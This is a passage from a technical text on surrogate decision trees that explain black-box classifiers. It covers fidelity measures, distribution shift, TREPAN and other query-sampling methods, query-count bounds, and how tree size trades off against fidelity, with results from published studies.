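Kappa is itself sensitive to class imbalance (*Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, 2024). Suppose the larger tree keeps its fidelity of 98.4% on approvals and 66.7% on refusals, but the black box refuses only 0.3% of applicants instead of 3%. Kappa falls from 0.59 to 0.18, although the tree is no worse on either class. The per-class figures are easier to interpret and should accompany kappa.

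### Fidelity at each leaf and in each group

Someone who receives an explanation from a surrogate reads one path, so the fidelity at the end of that path matters more to them than the average. The tree's overall fidelity is the weighted average of the leaf fidelities that State and colleagues describe:

```
Fidelity = Σ (share of inputs that reach leaf l) × (fidelity at leaf l)        (sum over the leaves l)
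```

Suppose the larger tree has three leaves:

| Leaf | Applicants | Matches with κ | Fidelity at the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: approve | 880 | 878 | 99.8% |
| B: approve | 84 | 76 | 90.5% |
| C: refuse | 36 | 20 | 55.6% |

The tree as a whole has a fidelity of 97.4%, but its only rule for refusals agrees with κ little more than half the time. With 36 applicants, the margin of error at leaf C is about 23 points, so the rule might disagree with κ more often than it agrees. These figures have to come from fresh inputs, because on D every leaf of a consistent tree has a fidelity of 100%, including a leaf based on a single row.

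Low fidelity can also be concentrated in a group whose members are spread over several leaves. If a tree matches κ for 70% of young applicants, who make up a tenth of the total, and for 97.8% of everyone else, its overall fidelity is 95%. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) proposes measuring the gap between average fidelity and fidelity in the group where it is lowest, which is 25 points here. It also proposes measuring the average difference in fidelity between groups. Both measures require the analyst to choose the groups in advance.

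### Fidelity for predicted probabilities

If κ returns probabilities and σ is a regression tree, the usual measure is R²:

```
R² = 1 − (mean of (κ(x) − σ(x))²) / (variance of κ(x))
```

An R² of 1 means the tree reproduces every probability, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting κ's average. For the four applicants in the earlier example, with approval probabilities of 0.51, 0.55, 0.95 and 0.99, one split reduced the variance from 0.0488 to 0.0004, so a tree with that split has an R² of 0.992. A tree with a single leaf has an R² of 0. Both trees have 100% fidelity on the predicted class, because κ approves all four applicants.

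The R package iml uses a slightly different formula. According to R Documentation, it divides the variance of the prediction differences, rather than their mean square, by the variance of κ's predictions, and it reports one value per class when there are several. A constant error has no variance, so a tree whose probabilities were all 0.2 too high would still score 1. The two formulas agree on the rows used to fit the tree, because each leaf predicts an average and the errors cancel out, but they can differ on other inputs.

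R² also depends on how much κ's outputs vary. For the two borderline applicants alone, the same tree makes the same errors but has an R² of 0, because those errors are as large as the variation in κ's outputs. A lower R² in one population than in another therefore does not prove that the surrogate's errors are larger there.

A surrogate with a high R² can still miss important behaviour. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a neural network that predicted medical insurance costs. The surrogate's R² was 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the true costs, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for an ordinary linear regression. The 8% of variation in the network's predictions that the surrogate missed included much of what made the network better than a simple model.

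The direction of the scale also varies between papers. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as the average loss between the surrogate's predictions and the black box's, so a lower score is better.

### Inputs unlike the fitting data

A fidelity estimate applies only to the distribution its inputs came from. Suppose that among a bank's current applicants, everyone who earns more than $30,000 owns a home and nobody else does. If κ tests only income and σ tests only home ownership, they agree on every applicant. The two features have the same information gain on D, so the learner may split on the wrong one. Now suppose the bank expands to a city where half the applicants earn more than $30,000, half own a home and the two are unrelated. Fidelity on that city's applicants is 50%, although neither model has changed. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) make this point with two perfectly correlated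 features in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*.

A change in the population can affect fidelity in two ways. First, it can send more inputs to the leaves where the tree is least reliable. If a recession moved the shares of applicants at leaves A, B and C to 60%, 20% and 20%, the weighted average would fall from 97.4% to 89%. An analyst can calculate this without new queries, but only if the fidelity at each leaf stays the same. Second, the applicants within a leaf can change, and the leaf's fidelity may change with them because κ may classify the new ones differently.

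*ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses surrogate trees to explain why a model's average prediction differs between two populations. Part of the difference arises because different shares of the two populations reach each leaf. The rest, which the paper calls unexplained, arises because the model's average prediction within a leaf differs between the populations. In one test, a neural network predicted diabetes for people with low or high family risk, and its average prediction was 0.083 higher for the high-risk group. An ordinary surrogate tree with ten leaves left 73% of that difference unexplained. A tree of the same size left 8.1% unexplained when the learner chose splits that kept the model's average prediction in each leaf similar across the two groups.

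The 73% shows that the leaves of an ordinary surrogate can group people whom κ treats quite differently once the population changes. It is not a fidelity score, and both trees were fitted to data from both populations. The improvement was smaller on a dataset of home-equity loans. Across 250 comparisons between US states and years, the specially grown trees, with eight leaves each, left less than 6% unexplained on average.

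Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether explanations fitted in one place were as faithful in another. They used records of 31,000 defendants from two states, 19,000 students from two school districts and 22,000 patients from two counties. For each dataset, they fitted explanations of a five-layer neural network to data from one place and measured fidelity in both. One method, MUSE, produces a global surrogate made of if–then rules, much like a surrogate tree. Their own method, ROPE, looks for rules that still match the network when a few features of an input change slightly.

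| Dataset | MUSE, same place | MUSE, other place | ROPE, same place | ROPE, other place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 75% | 59% | 64% | 61% |
| School | 66% | 51% | 65% | 63% |
| Health | 79% | 61% | 73% | 69% |

MUSE's fidelity fell by 15 to 18 points. The change of place may not explain the whole drop, because the same-place figures come from the rows used to fit the rules, and some loss is normal on any new data. A held-out sample from the same place would have separated the two effects. ROPE's fidelity fell by only 2 to 4 points. On the bail data, this was mostly because it started lower, and in the other state it was just 2 points higher than MUSE's. ROPE's advantage was clearer on the student and patient data. A version of ROPE that fitted a separate set of rules to each of several subgroups had the highest fidelity in the other place, at 71% to 78%.

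The most detailed study of this problem used simplified neural networks instead of trees. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on 200,000 sequences of nested brackets to predict which closing bracket comes next. They then simplified each network's attention mechanism, which selects the earlier symbols that matter for a prediction, and measured how often the simplified and original networks made the same prediction.

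A simplified version of the network that kept only four dimensions of the attention mechanism's internal representations agreed with the original almost 100% of the time on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still nearly perfect, so anyone who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated the network. Another simplification, which let the network attend to only one earlier symbol, would have led them to overestimate it. This version matched the original except on sequences nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better.

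Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with networks trained to predict the next character of Java code, simplifying one attention head at a time. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. It fell most when they simplified a head that helped the network repeat a word from earlier in the code. Agreement on such words was then 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. They found no clear drop in agreement on Java code that was nested more deeply than the training code.

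These simplifications altered the network's internals, whereas a surrogate tree is fitted to its outputs, so the numbers do not carry over to trees, though the likely cause may well. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a simplification keeps the features that account for most of the variation in familiar data and drops weaker ones that matter in other data. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this in a small network. With only two components of its internal representation, the network identified an easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on a hard one. A small surrogate tree is selective in a similar way, since its few tests use the features that best separate the rows of D.

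Fidelity does not always fall on unfamiliar inputs. Eshbaugh also fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicted Californian house prices, using only areas with incomes in the middle 80%. R² was about 0.65 in those areas and almost the same in the richest tenth, but 0.289 in the poorest tenth. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to the network behaving more nonlinearly in poor areas. Less variation in the network's predictions there could also have lowered R².

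The size of the change in the inputs also matters. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an experiment that moved a small network's inputs away from the training data in steps. A fixed explanation grew steadily less accurate, while one that adapted to the new inputs stayed accurate. These explanations described the network's internal activations, so this too is indirect evidence about trees.

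A bank can check a surrogate tree directly by measuring its fidelity again whenever the population changes. This doesn't require true outcomes, so the bank can do it long before it learns which new borrowers will repay. Comparing the tree's predictions with κ's for a thousand recent applicants gives a new estimate with the same 4.3-point margin. The bank also needs a new estimate if it retrains κ, even if its applicants stay the same.

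## Choosing which inputs to put to the black box

A tree learner has fewer rows to work with at each level down the tree. If each test halves the rows, a node in a tree built from 10,000 rows has about 300 after five tests and about 10 after ten tests, so the learner chooses the lowest splits from very few rows. A surrogate learner can get more labelled rows by querying the black box κ, so the analyst only has to decide which inputs to generate. A poor choice can make the surrogate less faithful than one fitted to the original rows alone.

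### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's 1995 algorithm for explaining neural networks, generates new inputs for every split. It first labels the network's training rows with the network's own answers, then grows the tree as follows:

1. Take the unfinished node with the highest priority score.
2. Collect the training rows that reach this node, and generate further inputs that would also reach it until there are at least 1,000 in total. Query κ on the new ones.
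3. Choose the best test for these inputs and create a branch for each outcome.
4. Query κ on more inputs from each branch to check whether they all belong to one class. If they do, make the branch a leaf. Otherwise add it to the list of unfinished nodes.
5. Repeat until the list is empty or the tree reaches its size limit.

To generate an input, TREPAN draws a random value for each feature, subject to the tests on the path. If the path requires a missed payment and an income above $30,000, every generated applicant meets both conditions. The other features follow their distributions in the training data, so if 60% of the training applicants own a home, about 60% of the generated ones do too. For numerical features, TREPAN estimates the distribution by placing a small bell curve over each observed value and adding up the curves.

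The priority score decides which node to expand next:

```
priority = reach × (1 − fidelity)
```

Reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those that the tree currently classifies as κ does. Suppose one node has a reach of 0.4 and a fidelity of 0.9, and another has a reach of 0.1 and a fidelity of 0.5. Their scores are 0.04 and 0.05, so TREPAN expands the second node first. A perfect subtree there would raise the whole tree's fidelity by five percentage points, compared with four at the first node. The score doesn't include how many tests such a subtree would need.

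### Tests that combine several conditions

An m-of-n test lists n conditions and is true when at least m of them hold. For example, a 2-of-3 test could require at least two of an income above $30,000, home ownership and a guarantor. A tree that tests one feature at a time needs five internal nodes to express this rule, while TREPAN needs one. The rule that approves anyone who meets at least 11 of 21 criteria takes 705,432 leaves in an ordinary tree, but would take only one 11-of-21 test.

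TREPAN builds these m-of-n tests greedily. It starts with the best single condition, then tries adding another, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. From "high income", for example, it can move to "high income or home owner" (1-of-2) or "high income and home owner" (2-of-2). *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) describes a later version that keeps the two best candidates at each step. To reduce the risk of overfitting when there are many possible conditions, it adds a condition only if that significantly changes how the test divides the inputs.

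M-of-n tests make it harder to generate inputs, because an input may have to satisfy several of them on one path. If the tests share features, finding such an input can be NP-hard. TREPAN therefore never uses a feature in two m-of-n tests on the same path.

Even a single m-of-n test can distort the sample. In Craven's worked example, inputs must meet at least one of two independent conditions, which have probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2. The procedure picks one condition to enforce, the first with probability 2/5 and the second with probability 3/5, and draws the other feature without constraint. This makes 40% of the generated inputs meet both conditions, when 25% should. Drawing both features without constraint and discarding inputs that meet neither condition would give the right proportions.

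### When TREPAN stops

ID3 makes a leaf as soon as all the rows at a node have the same class, even if there is only one row. TREPAN requires more evidence. The analyst chooses ε, the share of exceptions to tolerate at a leaf, and δ, the acceptable risk that the true share is higher. If every input so far has the same class, TREPAN continues to query until it has seen

```
z² × (1 − ε) / ε        (z = the normal distribution's one-sided cutoff for δ)
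```

inputs. Craven and Shavlik set both numbers to 0.05, which makes z about 1.645 and requires 52 inputs. If κ gives a different class for any of them, the node stays open for expansion.

The analyst also limits the number of internal nodes to keep the tree readable.

### TREPAN's results

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on small neural networks in four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA that help switch genes on), recognising protein-coding DNA, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. TREPAN used at least 1,000 inputs for each split, and its trees had at most 15 internal nodes. They compared these trees with C4.5 trees trained on the true classes.

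| Task | Rows | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 internal nodes | TREPAN internal nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

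Fidelity on test rows ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on the promoters task was not statistically significant.

Node counts understate the size of TREPAN's trees, since one node can contain many conditions. Its protein-coding tree has 10 nodes but 36 conditions, still far fewer than C4.5's 155. In the other three tasks, TREPAN's trees contain slightly or considerably more conditions than C4.5's. TREPAN also had the network's labels, extra inputs and a richer kind of test, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

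Craven's thesis separates these effects by removing one part of TREPAN at a time, on six tasks with 10,000 inputs per node. Without generated inputs, fidelity was clearly lower in three tasks, about the same in two and higher in one. It changed little for protein coding, probably because that task's 20,000 rows were already enough data. For heart disease and promoters, fidelity without generated inputs often fell as the tree grew, which is a sign of overfitting.

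In most tasks, m-of-n tests gave higher fidelity for the same number of nodes. Expanding the highest-priority node first had no clear advantage over growing the tree one level at a time, except that the analyst could stop at any size.

### Sampling from a fitted distribution

TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it ignores relations such as the one between income and home ownership. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Osbert Bastani, Carolyn Kim and Hamsa Bastani instead model the training data as a mixture of clusters, each with its own mean and spread for every feature. Features are independent within a cluster, but the clusters together can capture relations between them. For example, a cluster of low-income tenants and a cluster of high-income homeowners together reproduce much of the link between income and ownership.

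The model makes it easy to sample inputs for a particular node, because the tests on the path to it limit each feature to a range. Suppose the two clusters are equally large, with mean incomes of $25,000 and $60,000 and standard deviations of $5,000 and $10,000. The branch for incomes above $30,000 contains about 16% of the first cluster and almost all of the second. The sampler therefore draws 14% of its inputs for that branch from the first cluster and 86% from the second, taking incomes only from the part of each bell curve above $30,000.

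An older method, Breiman and Shang's "born-again trees" of 1996, instead draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that do not reach the node. If one input in 1,000 reaches a node, collecting 1,000 of them takes about a million draws, while the method of Bastani and colleagues needs only 1,000. In their tests on a diabetes-risk model and a pole-balancing controller, their trees were more faithful than CART trees and born-again trees at every size.

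As the number of samples per node grows, the extracted tree provably converges to the exact greedy tree, which is the tree the learner would build if it could calculate every gain exactly under the fitted distribution. For any ε and δ above zero, enough samples per node ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two trees agree on at least 1 − ε of inputs. The proof requires a smooth, bounded distribution and a unique best split at every node.

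The theorem does not give the number of samples needed, and it does not compare either tree with κ. For a parity rule such as the fraud filter's, all features tie at the root with zero gain, so the uniqueness assumption fails. The exact greedy tree is then a single leaf, but gains estimated from a sample differ slightly by chance, so the algorithm's first split is arbitrary however many inputs it samples.

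Bastani and colleagues also compared their method with CART on 12 combinations of dataset and black box, and their method was more faithful in all 12. The table gives F1 scores for the six classification cases.

| Dataset | Black box | CART | Bastani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | random forest | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Breast cancer | neural network | 0.949 | 0.956 |
| Dermatology | random forest | 0.967 | 0.970 |
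| Dermatology | neural network | 0.964 | 0.997 |
| Prostate cancer | random forest | 0.818 | 0.900 |
| Prostate cancer | neural network | 0.820 | 0.842 |

The gains range from 0.003 to 0.082. The scores are medians over 20 random divisions of the data, published without a measure of spread, so the smallest gains may be due to chance. The largest gain is on the prostate dataset, which is so small that CART has very few rows at each node.

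### Inputs that never occur

Suppose κ approves applicants only if they earn more than $30,000 and own a home. If half of the real applicants meet both conditions and the other half meet neither, a single test on income classifies every real applicant the same way κ does.

A sampler that draws the two features independently produces four equally common combinations, two of which no real applicant has. In the high-income branch, κ now approves only half of the generated applicants. The branch has a reach of 0.5 and a fidelity of 0.5, so its priority is 0.25, and TREPAN adds a test of home ownership. That test does not change the class of any real applicant. If the tree can have only 15 internal nodes, the test may take the place of one that would change how some real applicants are classified.

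In Craven's experiments, generated inputs lowered fidelity on the task of diagnosing telephone-line faults from 23 features, where each black box was a set of 20 neural networks. TREPAN's trees had a fidelity of 89.3% with generated inputs and more than 95% without them. Craven attributes the difference to the many known dependencies among the features, which the sampler did not account for.

The thesis version of TREPAN already had a partial remedy. It re-estimates the features' distributions at lower nodes, using only the training rows there, if the new distributions differ significantly from those higher up. In the loan example, all the training applicants in the high-income branch own a home, so all the applicants generated there would too. However, re-estimating the distributions made almost no difference to fidelity in any of the six tasks.

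Sampling uniformly, so that every possible value is equally likely, was worse still. It clearly lowered fidelity in three of the six tasks, most of all for telephone faults. Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, sample uniformly within each node's region, partly because this covers the whole region and simplifies their proofs about how splits stabilize as the number of samples grows. They consider it suitable for fewer than about 20 continuous features and suggest other sampling strategies for more.

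Unrealistic inputs can still be useful. In the loan example, income and home ownership always coincide among real applicants, so finding out which of the two κ uses requires an invented applicant, such as a high earner without a home. In the new city described earlier, where the two features are unrelated, the tree with one test would fall to 75% fidelity, while the tree with both tests would stay at 100%. An analyst who only wants to describe decisions about current applicants has less reason to include such inputs.

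### More realistic inputs

Generating rows from a density model, which estimates how all the features vary together, is one way to avoid impossible inputs. Bastani and colleagues use clusters, a simple example of such a model, and call for more expressive ones. Matching each feature separately is not enough. *Synthesis Without Training* (2026) describes a generator built mainly from the distributions of single columns. It scored between 0.874 and 0.984 for matching individual columns, but came last on all four datasets for matching relations between pairs of columns.

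Density models also need training data, which may be scarce when an analyst most wants extra inputs. *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?* (2026) tests whether a classifier can tell generated rows from real ones, with a score of 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On a clinical dataset with 200 or 500 real rows, several kinds of generator scored between 0.94 and 1.00, while a subsample of real rows scored 0.50. The generated rows may still be good enough for fitting a surrogate if they differ from real ones only in details that do not affect κ's output, such as rounding.

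More queries do not correct an unrealistic generator. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GEAR*, show this for small models trained to imitate a large one. Their bound on the error contains the sum

```
B × TV(P, Q) + 2C / √M
```

where M is the number of generated queries, and B and C are constants. TV(P, Q), the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the real distribution P and the generator's distribution Q give to any set of inputs. Quadrupling the queries halves the right-hand term but leaves the left-hand one unchanged. The same distance limits what fidelity on generated inputs can guarantee. If a tree agrees with κ on 98% of generated inputs and the distance is 0.3, its fidelity on real inputs could be as low as 68%.

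Qin and colleagues therefore train the small model on generated inputs first and then on real rows. Compared with training on real rows alone, this improved neural networks by about 1.8 to 2.4 points of AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases against their true classes. The result is encouraging but indirect, because AUC doesn't measure fidelity and the small models were not single trees. The second stage also uses true classes, which an analyst building a surrogate would replace with κ's outputs.

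The other remedy is to use only real inputs, as in the relabelling method from *MotherTree*. This rules out impossible combinations but leaves the lower nodes short of data. Real inputs without known outcomes can help, because κ supplies the labels. Craven gives the example of molecular biology, where many DNA sequences are still uncharacterised. A bank could similarly use loan applications it refused, even though it never learned whether those applicants would have repaid.

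### Choosing queries for what they reveal

Pereira, Khadka and Lei (2026) argue in *TabKD* that realistic inputs are not always the most informative, because they may miss the boundaries where κ's class changes. Their method needs no original data. It divides each feature into ranges, with limits where κ's predictions change, and trains a generator to cover every pair of ranges evenly. It also favours inputs on which the imitating model still disagrees with κ. Compared with five other methods on four datasets and four types of black box, TabKD achieved the highest agreement with κ in 14 of 16 cases.

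Pereira and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the black box, and a greedy tree might not benefit in the same way. In the fraud filter, even coverage includes all four combinations of card and address but makes them equally common, so neither feature has any information gain.

In *Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees*, Huang and Jin (2025) choose each query to rule out as many candidate trees as possible. With 50 yes/no features, there are about 3 × 10^24 ways to write a tree with ten internal nodes and two classes. If every query halved the number of candidates, 82 queries would be enough to find the right one. In experiments, they recovered the correct tree with a handful of queries, but the method assumes that the black box is itself a tree of limited depth. A neural network may match none of the candidates, and the queries could eventually rule them all out.

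Liu and Yang let a language model choose the queries by writing and running code to examine each stroke-prediction model. A run took a median of 12 tool calls and 16 minutes. Measured by R², the language model's surrogate was more faithful than a human analyst's for 28 of the 32 stroke-prediction models. Its formulas typically had about three times as many terms as the analyst's, so better queries may not be the only reason for the higher R².

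### How many queries are enough

Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, calculate how many queries guarantee a given fidelity. They build on a standard result about a learner that chooses from a finite set H of possible trees. If its tree agrees with κ on all of

```
(1/ε) × ln(|H| / δ)
```

random inputs from a distribution P, its fidelity under P is at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For trees with ten internal nodes and 50 yes/no features, a fidelity of 95% with 95% confidence requires about 1,190 inputs. Ozaki and colleagues extend the result to trees that disagree with κ on a few of the inputs. Allowing ten disagreements raises the requirement to about 2,000.

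The guarantee applies to the inputs used to build the tree, so it has to cover every tree the learner might have chosen. Testing a finished tree requires far fewer inputs, provided they are fresh. If the tree agrees with κ on all 59 fresh inputs drawn from P, the analyst can be 95% confident that its fidelity is at least 95%.

Sampling at every node takes many more queries. The table shows approximate upper limits for three published settings, excluding the extra queries TREPAN uses to check its leaves. TREPAN needs fewer queries if training rows make up part of each sample.

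| Method | Inputs per node | Nodes sampled | Total inputs | Time at 1 millisecond each | Time at 2 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN, 1995 | 1,000 | 15 | 15,000 | 15 seconds | 8 hours |
| Bastani and colleagues, diabetes tree | 1,000 | 31 | 31,000 | 31 seconds | 17 hours |
| TREPAN, 1996 | 10,000 | 63 | 630,000 | 11 minutes | 15 days |

Lu and Lee's method can need more queries, because it draws a new sample about 100 times at each node and keeps the most frequent split. With 1,000 inputs per sample, a single split would take about 100,000 queries. None of these methods suits a human black box, such as the examiners of salivary gland tumours, who could hardly give 1,000 verdicts per split.

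Sampling at each node also requires access to κ while the tree grows. Stored labels are no longer enough to try other settings, because a different test near the root changes the paths below it, and the learner must then generate and label new inputs for those paths.

An analyst may need fewer queries if the interface returns more than the predicted class. For instance, some lenders might give a refused applicant a counterfactual explanation, which states what changes would have led to approval. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) studies attacks that use such explanations to copy a model. Its method, TRA, reached perfect fidelity to decision trees and random forests with fewer queries than earlier attacks. The same techniques can be used to audit a model or to copy it, so owners of commercial models have a reason to limit analysts' queries.

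## The trade-off between fidelity and tree size

A small tree can reproduce only part of what a complicated black box does, however many queries the analyst makes. Adding tests usually brings the surrogate σ closer to κ, but it also gives the reader more to follow. The analyst therefore has to decide how large a gain in fidelity justifies an extra test.

### A price for each test

One way to decide is to set a price λ (lambda) for each test and look for the tree that minimises

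```
(1 − fidelity) + λ × (number of internal nodes)
```

If λ is 0.005, a test is worth adding only if it raises fidelity by at least half a percentage point. Vidal and Ferry's general version of this objective accepts any measure of disagreement with κ and any penalty on complexity. *Context-Adaptive Inference* lists tree depth and the number of rules among the possible penalties. CART's cost-complexity pruning makes the same kind of trade-off, and optimal-tree solvers can minimise the objective directly.

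Sometimes a test improves a tree's score only when combined with other tests. For example, the fraud filter flags an order when exactly one of card and address is domestic. If all inputs are equally likely, the best trees with zero, one, two and three tests have fidelities of 50%, 50%, 75% and 100%. At λ = 0.05 their scores are 0.50, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.15, so the tree with three tests is best, with the lowest score. A learner that stops as soon as the next test would raise the score would not add any tests.

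A fixed size limit, such as TREPAN's, can lead to a different tree than a penalty of λ per test. For the fraud filter, a limit of two tests would give the two-test tree, but no value of λ does, because any penalty low enough to make two tests better than none also makes three better than two.

### Why sloping boundaries take many leaves

Suppose κ compares two scores, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and approves an applicant when x1 is greater. If the scores are plotted on two axes, the boundary between the classes is the diagonal x1 = x2. An ordinary tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed threshold, so each leaf covers a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, and the tree can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

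To build one, divide the square into k columns of equal width and give each column a single threshold on x2, at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the column. The tree is then wrong in two small triangles per column. Each triangle has two sides of length 1/(2k) and an area of 1/(8k²), so the 2k triangles together cover

```
2k × 1/(8k²)  =  1/(4k)        of the square
```

A tree that divides the square into k columns has 2k leaves. If inputs are spread evenly over the square, five columns give 95% fidelity with 10 leaves, and 25 columns give 99% with 50 leaves. Halving the disagreement requires twice as many leaves.

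The column construction doesn't rule out a smaller tree, but for the diagonal a separate argument does. If a leaf contains the stretch of the diagonal from (a, a) to (b, b), it also contains the whole square with those two points as opposite corners. κ divides that square equally between the classes, so the leaf is wrong on at least half of it, an area of (b − a)²/2. The stretches in all the leaves add up to the full diagonal, and the total error is smallest when they are equal in length. A tree with L leaves therefore disagrees with κ on at least 1/(2L) of the unit square, which is exactly what the columns achieve.

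The number of leaves grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose the classifier κ approves when the last of n scores is greater than the average of the others. Dividing each of the other n − 1 scores into k bands produces k^(n−1) columns, and splitting each column at one threshold on the last score gives 2 × k^(n−1) leaves.

| Features in the rule | Leaves for at least 95% fidelity | Leaves for at least 99% fidelity |
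|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | 32 | 578 |
| 4 | 54 | 5,488 |
| 5 | 162 | 41,472 |

For three or more features, these figures apply only to this grid, and a better tree may need fewer leaves. Features that κ does not use do not add to the count.

The rule is simple, and a tree whose nodes could test weighted sums of features would need only one test to represent it. But the reader of such a tree would have to interpret a weighted sum at every node.

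*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) compares three kinds of local surrogate for explaining individual predictions of a neural network with four hidden layers: a linear formula, a greedy tree and a "neural decision tree", in which each yes/no test becomes a gradual transition. The table gives each surrogate's R² against the network's outputs near the inputs being explained.

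| Dataset | Linear formula | Greedy tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural decision tree was more faithful than the greedy tree on all eight datasets. On Diabetes and Ames Housing, even the linear formula beat the greedy tree by more than 0.3, as one would expect where the network's output rises or falls steadily with several features. These results are local, and a global surrogate would have to cover much more varied behaviour.

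Gradual tests make a tree harder to read because an input goes partly down both branches. Its prediction blends several leaves, so no single path fully explains it. On six of the eight datasets, explanations from the neural decision tree also varied more between repeated runs than those from the greedy tree.

### Fidelity at different sizes

Even a tree with 100 leaves can often disagree with its black box. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka (2026) fitted a tree of that size, with a depth of 18, to a neural network that chooses switching actions in a power grid. The tree picked the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. Agreement rose to 99.9% when a match within the top three actions was enough. One leaf near the top of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and gives them all the same action, so much of the agreement may come from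 one common case.

Greater size did not guarantee fidelity in this study. A random forest with 190,628 nodes, fitted to the same labels as the smaller tree, agreed with the network in only 63.3% of test states. Each state had three labels, drawn at random from the network's action probabilities. Dmitruka suggests that the forest blurred these inconsistent labels, while the smaller tree learned the most common ones.

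*Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* (Di Castro and Bertini, 2019) reports fidelity at several depths for trees fitted to three black boxes, which were trained on a credit-risk dataset from the scoring company FICO. The number of tests, in brackets, follows from the paper's node counts if every split is two-way.

| Depth limit | Nearest neighbours | Linear discriminant analysis | Neural network |
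|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94.0% (55) | 95.4% (56) | 94.2% (50) |
| 8 | 97.6% (117) | 98.8% (110) | 97.7% (101) |
| 10 | 99.6% (168) | 99.8% (129) | 99.3% (145) |
| 12 to 14 | 100% (176) | 100% (135) | 100% (162) |

For the neural network, going from depth 6 to depth 8 adds 51 tests and raises fidelity by 3.5 percentage points. The next step adds 44 tests but raises fidelity by only 1.6 points. With a penalty of 0.05 points per test (λ = 0.0005), the depth-8 tree is the best of the four, but doubling the penalty makes the depth-6 tree the best.

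Linear discriminant analysis classifies by comparing a weighted sum of the features with a cutoff, so its boundary is a sloping plane. The tree needs 135 single-feature tests to reproduce this one comparison on the dataset.

Di Castro and Bertini do not report holding back rows to measure fidelity. Their trees reach 100% fidelity to all three black boxes, which suggests that they measured it on the rows used to fit the trees, where a large enough tree can always match the black box. Fidelity on new applicants was probably lower, and might have stopped rising before the trees reached full depth.

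The tree size needed for a perfect match also depends heavily on the dataset. Averaged over the black boxes tested, it was 13 nodes, including leaves, for the small Iris flower dataset and 319 for a demographic dataset.

### Getting more from a small tree

**Models in the leaves.** A model-based tree fits a small model, such as a linear formula, in each leaf instead of predicting a constant there. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues tested four algorithms for growing such trees in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*. In one simulation, the black boxes had learned a function with three features between −1 and 1:

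```
x1 + 4 × x2 + 3 × x2 × x3
```

The last term is an interaction, because the effect of x2 depends on x3. A linear formula can't express it, but within a narrow band of x3 the effect of x2 is nearly constant. Dividing x3 into L equal bands, one per leaf, leaves 0.15/L² of the variation unexplained, so R² should be 0.963 with two leaves and 0.999 with 16. Herbinger and colleagues measured the same values on test data when the black box was a linear model with the correct interaction. When it was XGBoost, which adds up many small trees, R² was 0.963 with an average of 2.3 leaves and 0.991 with an average of 14.3. A two-leaf tree that predicts a constant in each leaf could explain only 60% of the variation in this function.

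The drawback is that each leaf now contains a formula. With three features, a tree with 16 leaves has 64 coefficients, and Herbinger and colleagues warn that interpretability drops quickly as the number of leaves grows. For smooth interactions like this one, they suggest considering a single global model with a few two-feature terms instead.

The choice of algorithm also affects the trade-off. In another simulation, the function followed a different linear formula in each of four regions. SLIM, which tries every possible split, always found a tree with four leaves for XGBoost at one setting. MOB, which first selects a feature with a statistical test, tended to split on the wrong feature and fitted worse despite using many more leaves. On smooth interactions, however, MOB fitted as well as SLIM and produced more stable trees.

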